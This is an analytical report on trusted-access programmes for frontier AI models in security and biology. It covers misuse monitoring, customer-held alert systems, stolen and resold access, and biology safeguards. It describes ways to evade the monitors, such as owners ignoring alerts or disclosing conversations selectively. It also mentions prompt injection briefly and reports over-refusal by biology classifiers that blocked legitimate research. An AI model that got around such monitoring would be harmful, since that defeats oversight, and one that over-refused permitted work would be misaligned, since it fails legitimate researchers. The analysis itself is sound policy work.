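Misuse is easier to detect when it looks unusual. An ordinary user who suddenly starts writing exploits and trying to hide them from antivirus software stands out, but the same activity could be routine for an approved penetration tester.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer monitors 10,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to abusers, and its detector catches 9 of those 10. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts, but that rate rises to 10% if the honest users do authorized attack work.

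| | Ordinary work | Authorized attack work |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Honest accounts flagged | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | About 8% | About 0.9% |
| Review time, at 30 minutes per flag | About 55 hours | About 500 hours |

In the second case, the detector catches just as many abusers, but fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts belongs to one. A reviewer who has cleared 100 honest testers in a row may well clear the next account too quickly. The developer could make the detector less sensitive until it again flags only 1% of honest accounts, but it might then catch 4 abusers instead of 9.

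An honest user's account is more likely to be falsely flagged than any one of its conversations. Zhang and colleagues report a 1% false-positive rate for conversations. If errors were independent, an honest user with 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A developer therefore can't investigate every account with a single flag. It has to consider how serious the flags are and whether they form a pattern, which is another reason to keep records over time.

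There is little public evidence about how well this monitoring works for approved users. The 2025 espionage campaign predates both companies' current schemes, and Pogorelec's account of the 2026 campaign doesn't mention trusted access. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure, which concerned ChatGPT, not the security schemes. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often its monitoring flags approved users, how many of those flags are correct or how long it takes to find an abuser.

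### Evidence that could tell a tester from an intruder

Better classifiers are of limited help because an authorized test and a crime may involve identical commands. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation.

Ownership is the easiest to check. A company can prove that it controls a website by placing a code chosen by the developer on the site or in its domain records, as many online services already require. If the company's red team attacks only systems registered this way, the developer can automatically clear most of the flags the team triggers. OpenAI plans to give its safeguards identifiers for customers' systems, which could support such a check.

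A firm that tests other people's systems would need a signed authorization from each owner. The authorization should name the systems, the permitted methods, the start and end dates, and someone at the owner's company who can confirm it. The developer should look up that person's contact details independently, since a forger could supply a friend's phone number. For bug hunters, the published rules of a bounty programme could serve the same purpose.

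Suppose such documents clear 95% of the honest accounts in the second case and none of the abusers. About 50 false flags and 9 real ones would remain, so roughly 1 flag in 7 would be real. If three of the abusers forged convincing documents, the developer would miss them and the share would fall to about 1 in 9, which is still much better than 1 in 100.

The developer can also look at what the user does next. An honest tester usually stays within the agreed dates and writes a report for the owner. Copying large quantities of customer records or trying to sell access to a network would be hard to explain as a test. The number of targets is weaker evidence, because a busy testing firm and a criminal group may both attack dozens of organizations in a month.

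All of this depends on the target appearing in the log. If an AI agent carries out the attack, its log will usually include the addresses it contacted and the commands it ran. But a user can ask for an exploit, copy it to another computer and use it there. The log then shows that the user obtained the exploit, but not where it went. A prosecutor might later match the code to an attack if the victim found a copy and the developer still had the conversation.

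### The conflict with confidentiality

Many customers understood why Anthropic wanted to keep records but couldn't agree to it. When Anthropic stores a bank's prompts, the bank may have to tell its own customers that another company holds their data, rewrite contracts and satisfy its internal audit rules. Some information, such as legally privileged documents and drug safety reports, is open only to people with the right training and clearance, which an Anthropic reviewer would normally lack.

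*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The article also objects that customers can't predict when a reviewer might read their data, since the companies haven't published specific criteria for what they consider unsafe.

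It is fair to object to a developer keeping its detection rules secret, but publishing them in full would help attackers stay just below the threshold. The developer could publish the broad categories it looks for and the number of conversations its staff open each year without revealing how the detector works.

Stored records also create risks. A thief who broke into a developer's archive of security conversations might find unrepaired flaws from hundreds of companies in one place. Courts can demand records too. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made OpenAI keep conversations it would otherwise have discarded, even ones that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data.

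### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a compromise in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, EFS for short, that monitors records while the customer keeps them. It works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go into the customer's own cloud storage. According to Anthropic, neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
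2. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys and decides which of its staff can read it.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic runs the systems on its own platform, while Amazon or Google runs them for customers who buy Claude as part of that company's cloud service.
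4. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security staff collect the alert, find the conversations in their own records and decide what to do.

Customers can choose these features separately. A company could, for example, hold its own encryption keys but still let Anthropic's staff review flags.

The system has only just come into use. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec described EFS as a public beta for eligible organizations, with support for Microsoft's platform still to come.

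While they waited, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule to close a gap in detection, and for some weeks it accepted that gap for these customers. This suggests that Anthropic was willing to make exceptions to the rule for commercial reasons. It doesn't show that the rule was unnecessary, since Anthropic may have judged these customers to be low-risk.

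The term "customer-held" can also mislead readers about who can read the data. The monitoring software has to decrypt conversations to analyse them, wherever they are stored. EFS keeps them from Anthropic's staff but not from software that Anthropic or its cloud partners operate. It is unclear how EFS fits with Anthropic's general right to keep flagged content for two years, because the public descriptions of EFS don't mention that right.

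### Private Safety Processing

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, in August. OpenAI's existing checks for Zero Data Retention customers examine one interaction at a time, and the new system adds a check across related interactions. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

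OpenAI's automated systems analyse the content in either location. When they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the conversations, even after a flag. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can investigate using its own records and choose what to share in an appeal.

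| | Anthropic's 30-day retention, on its own platform | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer uses its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic | Anthropic, Amazon or Google | OpenAI |
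| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full, and OpenAI as a category and severity |
| In use in early December 2026 | Yes | Yes, in public beta | Tested with early customers in August, with no launch notice found |

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have announced a launch or released the paper. Outsiders therefore can't check how the system would read encrypted content without exposing it to OpenAI's staff, or how often it would raise false alarms.

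### Why developers and customers accept these terms

Developers have a commercial reason to let customers hold the records. In an August risk report quoted by DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic admitted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike its retention rule, and that the company could lose business to rivals without such a rule. OpenAI announced its alternative that same month, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's rule in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

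Safety and sales partly align. If a bank rejects a developer's retention rule and moves to a model with no monitoring across sessions, the rule detects no misuse at that bank. A weaker arrangement that customers accept may therefore catch more misuse than a stricter one they avoid. Under the weaker arrangement, the developer also no longer has to guard a large store of other companies' secrets.

Customers mainly like having their own people do the reviewing. Large companies already monitor staff for signs of insider crime, and many told Anthropic that they wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. An internal reviewer can ask the head of the red team whether a suspicious scan was part of a planned test and find out in minutes, whereas Anthropic's reviewers would have to write to the company and wait.

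Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators count as globally important. Wells Fargo's security chief said the bank got "exactly what we asked for". Help Net Security cautioned that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, not a sample of the market. Customers also take on the new work of answering alerts. A bank probably has a team on duty all night, but a three-person testing firm may not answer a Saturday alert until Monday.

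### When customers review their own flags

How well customer review works depends on who is misusing the account.

If a customer's login is stolen, the customer is a victim too and has good reason to act. EFS suits this case well because an alert can go straight to people who know what normal activity looks like and can change the password immediately.

A rogue employee is a slightly harder case. The firm usually wants the misuse to stop, and the alert may reveal misuse its managers had missed. But the firm might quietly dismiss the employee and tell nobody, particularly if it could lose access to the model by admitting what happened. The employee could then apply for trusted access through another firm, and the organization they attacked might never learn how the intruder got in. Alerts also fail if the rogue employee is the person who reads them, which is quite likely at a small firm.

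The arrangement is weakest when the firm's owners are behind the misuse. Under EFS, the alert goes to them, and they can ignore it. It may also help them by showing which activity the detector flagged. Anthropic would still have whatever its checks on single requests recorded, but those checks are looser for approved users. Its announcement does not mention any requirement for customers to respond to a Safety Case, or any copy going to Anthropic if they do nothing.

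OpenAI's design is better in this respect, because OpenAI would also receive a signal and could suspend the account without the owner's cooperation. But the signal contains little detail, so an authorized test and a break-in might both produce a label such as "exploit development, high severity". With 1,000 false flags for every 9 real ones, OpenAI couldn't reasonably suspend everyone with that label. It would have to ask for an explanation, and a dishonest customer could share only the conversations that looked innocent.

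A developer could make selective disclosure harder by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text. The developer could later check whether the customer had edited or withheld part of the record, without having stored the text itself. An outside auditor could also inspect a random sample of serious alerts at the customer's offices. Neither company has publicly described such a measure.

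The risk is lower for the large banks that helped design EFS, which have regulators, internal auditors and a lot to lose, than for a small firm paid to attack other people's systems. Anthropic seems to recognize this distinction in its Cyber Verification Program, which lets organizations with an existing exemption use ZDR for internal work. It makes more sense to require records that the developer can read for client work, where a false claim of permission would harm an outsider.

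Customer-held records could also make it harder to connect attacks across customers. A developer that holds every customer's records could notice several customers asking about the same hospital, but software that examines each customer's storage separately may find only a few minor oddities. Both developers cite misuse spread across several accounts as a reason for monitoring, but neither has explained whether its new system can compare different customers' accounts.

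## How access reaches people who were never vetted

Developers vet the person or organization that applies for access, and the contract and its penalties bind that applicant. Other people can skip the vetting by stealing, borrowing or buying an approved customer's access, or by using a product the customer has built on the model. Logs show which account sent a request, but not who was using the account. In April 2026, one group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it.

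### The Mythos incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and offered it only to the organizations in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

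The group seems to have combined a contractor's access with an informed guess about where Anthropic hosted the model. According to The Next Web's summary of the Bloomberg report, an employee of a company working for Anthropic was at least partly involved. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

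Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment. These first statements, made before the investigation was finished, don't establish who the users were, how they got in, or whether Anthropic had noticed them before Bloomberg did. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had the model in late April, but it doesn't show when the group got access or what it had been doing with the model.

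The person who spoke to Bloomberg said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is reassuring about this group, but the incidents that become public are probably among the milder ones. Hobbyists who want to try an unreleased model may enjoy showing it to a reporter, whereas a ransomware gang would keep quiet. The case therefore gives little idea of how often criminals have found similar ways in.

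David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". The figure is a guess, but with that many people, even a small risk per person can make a leak likely. If 2,000 people had access and each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. That is speculation, because this group reportedly had a contractor's help and a foreign intelligence service would have needed its own way in.

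The reported access came through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so Anthropic's choice of partners made no difference. An unpublished address is a weak barrier because people can guess or leak it. It is safer to check on every request whether the account may use the requested model. If the reports are right, the vendor's environment either lacked such a check or accepted an account that an approved person had shared.

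### Stolen logins and keys

People often lose passwords by typing them into fake login pages. A six-digit code from a phone doesn't help much, because a thief can collect the code on the same page and pass it straight to the real site. A physical security key prevents this. It holds a secret that never leaves the device and responds only to login requests from the web address where its owner registered it, so a thief with a lookalike page gets nothing useful.

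OpenAI gave existing individual users of Daybreak until October 1 to register such a key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Users who later remove the key can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the login of someone who has lost every key, so a thief can't talk them into doing it. Users can recover an account with a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait, but an honest user who has lost the recovery key too may never get back in.

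A thief can still bypass the login. After a user logs in, the browser stores a cookie that keeps them logged in from page to page. Malware that copies the cookie may let a thief continue the session from another computer.

A physical key also can't correct a mistake in the original vetting. OpenAI disclosed a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. Its notice doesn't give the number of accounts or describe the fault. Those users may all have been honest, but a more secure login would not have kept out any who weren't, because it only confirms that the same person has come back.

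Software usually identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Programmers sometimes accidentally leave these keys in shared code. Anthropic's rules on keys and other security controls depend on the tier, and the rules for Defense Access will change on December 15, 2026.

| Control | Defense Access until December 15 | Defense Access from December 15 | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
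|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | The same, plus single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days | No static or long-lived keys | Turned off in the developer console | Turned off in the developer console |
| Computers | None listed | None listed | Controlled by the organization | Also managed, with malware protection |
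| Limits on outgoing network traffic | None listed | None listed | Required | Required |
| Background checks | None listed | None listed | Required | Required |
| Approved users | No default limit | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen one works. A thief who takes a key at a random point in the week can use it for three and a half days on average, which is long enough for an AI agent to carry out an attack. To prepare for December 15, Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the cloud platform where a program runs confirms the program's identity and the program receives a temporary credential. Programmers then have no permanent key to leave in a shared file, but a thief who controls the computer running the program can still send requests from it.

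Anthropic's rules for the upper tiers are inconsistent about keys. Applicants must attest that they replace keys every seven days, yet the set-up instructions for the developer console require them to turn keys off. The stricter rule probably applies in the console, where a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements.

OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an allowlist, so a stolen key should fail if a criminal uses it from their own server. The allowlist won't stop a criminal who has broken into the customer's network, because those requests come from an approved address. A GPT-6 Cyber project with zero data retention must also have Private Safety Processing set up, so OpenAI is apparently supplying that system to some customers already.

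### Dishonest employees

An employee with a valid login can misuse it without stealing anything. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk in its upper tiers partly by limiting how many people have access. The limits are 75 and 25 people, including administrators, and an organization can add only people on the team it named in its application.

The limits help, but they apply to each organization separately. With the same 1-in-1,000 chance per person as before, a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of a leak, and a team of 25 about 2.5%. If 100 organizations each had 75 users, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. Defense Access, which accepts the widest range of applicants, has no default limit, though its users get a less permissive model.

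Background checks may exclude people with a record of fraud or theft, but they can't predict a first offence. Anthropic also has to rely on the organization's attestation for background checks and network controls, although its own software can count users and check whether keys are disabled. A careless firm could attest in good faith and then forget to check the next person it hires.

Limits on outgoing traffic can stop an employee from sending an exploit to a home computer or pointing an AI agent at a stranger's server, but an employee who can read the exploit on a screen can still photograph it. Company-controlled computers make copying riskier because the firm can record what its staff do on them, but a short program is easy to retype.

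Former employees who keep their access are a simpler problem. With single sign-on, closing someone's company account also ends their access to Claude. Without it, an administrator has to remove the person separately. Anthropic lists single sign-on as a requirement only for Specialized Access, so a testing firm in the Red Team tier could forget to remove a tester who left after an argument.

### Shared and resold access

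Most login controls are designed for account holders who want to keep other people out, so they offer little protection when a holder sells access. The seller can log in and forward buyers' requests to the model without handing over a password or physical key. All the requests then come from the approved customer's computer and address. Physical keys and allowlists do little against this, so the developer depends on noticing unusual activity.

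People were reselling AI access before the current schemes began. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025), Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' login details exposed in public sources, used them to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft divided the network into those who built the tools, those who supplied them and those who used them, so two groups stood between the legitimate customer and the person typing the prompt. Microsoft sued several members, but only after the harm had begun.

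The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, published a warning titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24, 2026. The agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Developers designed much of that software for red teams. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October.

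The warning is about access to AI models in general. In Martin's account, the agency doesn't mention trusted-access accounts or explain how the resellers get what they sell, which might come from stolen keys, accounts in false names or ordinary subscriptions. The agency also said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no new capability, so the attackers it has seen may not have needed a trusted account.

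The warning is good evidence that a market for resold access exists, and trusted accounts could be sold there too. A buyer would presumably pay more for an account that refuses less, but the seller would take a bigger risk because the developer knows their real name. Cheap open models also limit what buyers will pay, so a trusted account would probably be worth most to an attacker who needs something those models do badly, such as writing an exploit for a well-defended target.

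### Client work and products

An approved company can also pass on access without meaning to. If a security firm connects its public chatbot to the project where its testers use a permissive model, the model's developer applies the firm's looser rules to requests from strangers.

Anthropic tries to prevent this by treating client work and products as external use, which needs separate approval. It divides external use into three types by how much control the customer has over the model.

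| Type | What the customer gets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, with no prompting and no raw output | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | A defensive tool, with no way to direct the model or see its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Any other product, such as one in which customers can prompt the model | Not yet available |

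To serve customers, a firm must already have approval for internal use, and it needs a new approval for each service or product. It also accepts the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic can remove firms that serve customers without the new approval. Independent bug-bounty research counts as internal use because it isn't work for a client, even though the researcher is examining someone else's software.

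A managed service keeps a vetted person between the model and the client. If a client asks for a test of a competitor's website, the tester can refuse to start without proof of permission. The main weakness is that a client can forge the proof. The client could then receive a report with working instructions for breaking into a company it doesn't own, even though the testing firm followed every rule on who may use the model.

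The firm behind a constrained product may not review each result. Its customers can't prompt the model directly, which limits what they can get from it, but they can still misuse the product because they choose what the model reads. Someone could upload stolen source code to a tool that looks for flaws and receive a list of ways to attack the code's owner. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in a file that the tool analyses, a technique called prompt injection. Checking that customers own the code they upload would address the first problem but not the second.

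Under OpenAI's simpler rule, Daybreak customers may not resell access, forward other people's requests to it or build it into a product. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outsiders to its separate Daybreak Partner Program. A testing firm's own staff can still test a client's systems if they have explicit permission. OpenAI therefore appears to require less paperwork than Anthropic for ordinary client work, but its standard scheme excludes constrained products that Anthropic would consider.

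Both companies rely on customers to keep internal and public traffic apart. Organizations on Anthropic's Team plan can't give users different levels of access, so Anthropic tells them not to use the same organization to serve clients without approval for external use. A small company could easily miss that instruction, particularly if the person who builds its products isn't the one who applied.

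### From the signature to the person acting

Even in an approved arrangement, several people can come between the person who signs for access and the person who uses it. For example, a company officer might sign off on a managed service. An administrator then assigns the access to a workspace, a team leader starts an AI agent there, and a freelancer whom the officer may never have met tells the agent what to test.

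If something goes wrong, an investigator has to follow that chain in the firm's records. Suppose the investigator can identify the next person from the records 80% of the time. The investigator would then get from the officer to the administrator in 80% of cases, but to the freelancer in only 51%. If the freelancer had lent the login to a friend, the chance of finding the friend would be 41%, and probably lower, because friends don't usually keep records of lending each other logins.

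Suppose a vetted firm gives a freelancer its login, and the freelancer shares it with a friend. The firm faces the same penalty however many people the login passes through, so it still has a reason to supervise its staff. The friend has much less to fear, because they signed nothing and may never have seen the terms. The penalty therefore helps prevent misuse by the friend only if the firm can find out who they are, or if the freelancer is too worried about being caught to share the login.

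Temporary credentials for software are harder to steal than permanent keys, but they identify a program, and several employees may be able to give that program instructions, so the firm needs its own record of who started each task. Anthropic's requirement for company-domain accounts in the upper tiers is more useful here because it connects each login to someone the employer should be able to name.

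Anthropic also has a way to vet people who reach its models through another company. Users of a third-party platform that runs on Claude can get an enrolment link from the platform and then apply to Anthropic themselves for Defense Access or Red Team Access. Anthropic then knows who each of these users is and can withdraw one user's access without cutting off everyone else. Companies that want to sell unconstrained products could ask their customers to apply this way. Many customers would probably refuse, since they buy such a product partly to avoid applying for access.

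## Access for biologists and AI safety researchers

The owner of a network can permit a tester to attack it, and bears much of the loss if the test goes wrong. A university can approve an experiment that might make a virus more contagious, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone the virus might infect if it escaped. Developers who offer trusted access to biologists therefore have to rely on the employer's purpose and supervision.

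The worst outcome is also far worse in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can restore its servers from backups after an attack, but nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading. A penalty that would ruin a university would cover only a tiny part of the cost of a pandemic, and someone who wants to start a pandemic may not care about money or prison.

Biological misuse may cause harm long after the conversation that contributed to it. An extortionist can use an exploit on the day a model writes it, whereas someone making a pathogen would probably need months in a laboratory. By then, a developer that keeps records for 30 days would have deleted them unless its systems had flagged something. Investigators might not even know that there had been a crime, because scientists can disagree for years about the origin of an outbreak, as they have with COVID-19. The delay gives others a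 chance to intervene, for example when the person orders DNA from a supplier that screens its customers. But records are less useful for punishing biological misuse, so developers have more reason to keep blocking the riskiest answers, even for approved users.

### What strict blocking costs researchers

Medical research often requires dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either could look like a request for help making a weapon.

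Anthropic responded to this difficulty by blocking almost all biology queries to Fable 5 when it released the model in June, and having a weaker model answer them. It knew this would frustrate biologists, but reasoned that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%.

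That figure mostly reflects eased restrictions for people who aren't researchers. Fable refused fewer requests to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help students, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits. Anthropic acknowledged that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The available false-alarm rates don't show how often developers block legitimate scientists. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by the life-science consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes Anthropic's estimate that false alarms occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions when Fable 5 came out. But that is an average over all users and subjects. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and the classifier interrupted every one of them, the average could still be below 5%.

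According to the article, total fallbacks fell by 67% on Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, and by 7% on the platform for software developers after the August update. If the update cut biology fallbacks by 85% on both, biology had caused about four in five fallbacks on the chat service and one in twelve on the developer platform.

OpenAI's 98.9% score for avoiding needless refusals in biology, from its GPT-5.6 tests, has a similar limitation: it covers harmless requests, so it is a poor guide to how the model treats a virologist whose work is legitimate but dual-use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested Anthropic's safeguards for the opposite error, answering hazardous requests. According to IntuitionLabs, the safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in that test, though a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%.

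Fallbacks can also spoil an experiment without stopping it. Anthropic's classifiers scan connected files and search results as well as what the user types, so a paper about a virus in a shared folder can trigger a switch to a weaker model. The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Suppose a laboratory asks Fable to classify 200 samples and the weaker model handles 30 of them. The change of model may cause some of the differences in the results. Claude labels each answer with the model that wrote it, but the laboratory has to save and check those labels.

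### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

OpenAI describes three kinds of access for life scientists, and Anthropic has one programme.

| Arrangement | Who can get it | What approval provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions that already have a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations whose research fits their stated mission | Use of OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
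| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations worldwide | A model specialized for life-science research |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals at vetted organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is the clearest about what changes for approved users. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, and gives approved institutions fuller answers in dual-use areas. The models still block anything associated with making weapons or with "other acute risks", and OpenAI still monitors for abuse. OpenAI doesn't define "other acute risks", so a scientist planning work on a dangerous virus can't tell beforehand which steps the model will help with.

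The most detailed conditions are in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Customers may use the access only for activities that appear in their approved application and that their own institution has authorized. Examples range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. Customers also attest that they have:

- rules on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel
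- controls on insider risk, including regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, unauthorized access or any other breach. The terms on false applications, suspension and indemnity are much the same as those in OpenAI's security addendum.

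The institution's authorization is the nearest substitute for the network owner's permission. It provides some protection because a biosafety committee can ask about ventilation, training and waste, which OpenAI cannot inspect through a chat window. But the committee works for the institution that wants the research done. A named overseer is also a better safeguard at a large drug company than in a four-person laboratory, where the overseer may be the person running the experiment.

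GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, has similar conditions. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form asked for a person accountable for safety, access limited to staff with an approved need, and a government ID check. OpenAI started with US customers and opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11 (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). It also sponsors access for trusted developers of defences against biological threats.

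Rosalind gives its users extra skill, though the evidence is uneven. The model beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research work such as finding literature and designing protocols. In a separate test on unpublished RNA sequences, OpenAI compared Rosalind with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten submissions from the model ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what the sequences do and around the 84th at generating new ones, so a scientist who can't tell which of ten answers is best would get less from the model.

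Anthropic began more cautiously. In late August, it still restricted biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on a programme for professionals, which had just enrolled its first participants. The programme was an invitation-only beta in early September, according to IntuitionLabs. By the time of Fable 5.2, affected teams could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Approved organizations can also get Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes as its most capable class of model for biology research. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also applies by default to biologists who use Mythos 5.2.

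Google doesn't appear to have a public scheme that relaxes Gemini's biology safeguards for approved scientists, but it has restricted access to some specialized tools. In 2025 it offered its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, to research organizations through a trusted-tester programme. In 2024 Google DeepMind released the trained weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Scientists had to request the weights and agree not to share them or use them commercially. The ban on commercial use mainly protects Google's business, and Google can't log what scientists do with the weights on their own computers.

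All these arrangements favour people with an employer. An independent bug hunter can get Anthropic's Defense Access, but OpenAI's biology schemes accept only organizations. Restricting access to organizations is easier to justify in biology than in security, because legitimate work on dangerous pathogens requires a properly equipped laboratory. The restriction is harder on people who only analyse data, such as a retired epidemiologist studying public virus sequences at home.

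### Biological design tools

Many of the AI models biologists use are biological design tools rather than chatbots. They learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences, and they predict or generate new ones. University groups build many of these tools and publish them for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Biology AI models are scaling rapidly* (2025) found that only 3% of the 375 biological models it surveyed had any safeguards.

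*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), written by Sarah Carter and colleagues for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, considers two remedies. Developers could build safeguards into a tool or manage who gets to use it. Under managed access, the developer could keep the tool on a server, check each user's identity and purpose, and record what they design.

Built-in safeguards are weak once people can download a model. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data so that it would be bad at designing them. In a 2025 study, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, which restored some of the missing ability. Keeping the model on a server would have prevented users from retraining it without permission, but a university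 group with one grant may not be able to pay for the server and review applicants.

Developers could also have another organization vet users. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some escaped the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers wanted other scientists to be able to check the work without giving attackers the sensitive data, so they gave that data to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization. IBBIS reviews each requester's identity, affiliation and purpose, and grants access according to how hazardous the material is. An independent gatekeeper has no product to sell and no reason to reject a critic of the company that made the tool, but it still has to judge intentions from documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

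Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that more than 100 scientists have called for controls at an earlier stage, on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training. Such controls could have made Evo 2's gap harder to fill, because retraining requires sequences. They would work best for data that laboratories haven't yet published, since many viral genomes have been public for years.

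### A trial with novices

How strict these controls should be depends on how much models help people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best direct test so far, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resembled reverse genetics, a method of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use AI models.

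The models made no statistically significant difference to the main result. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

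Hardly anyone in either group finished, so the main result depends on about nine people. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models couldn't turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks, but weak evidence that the models gave no help at all.

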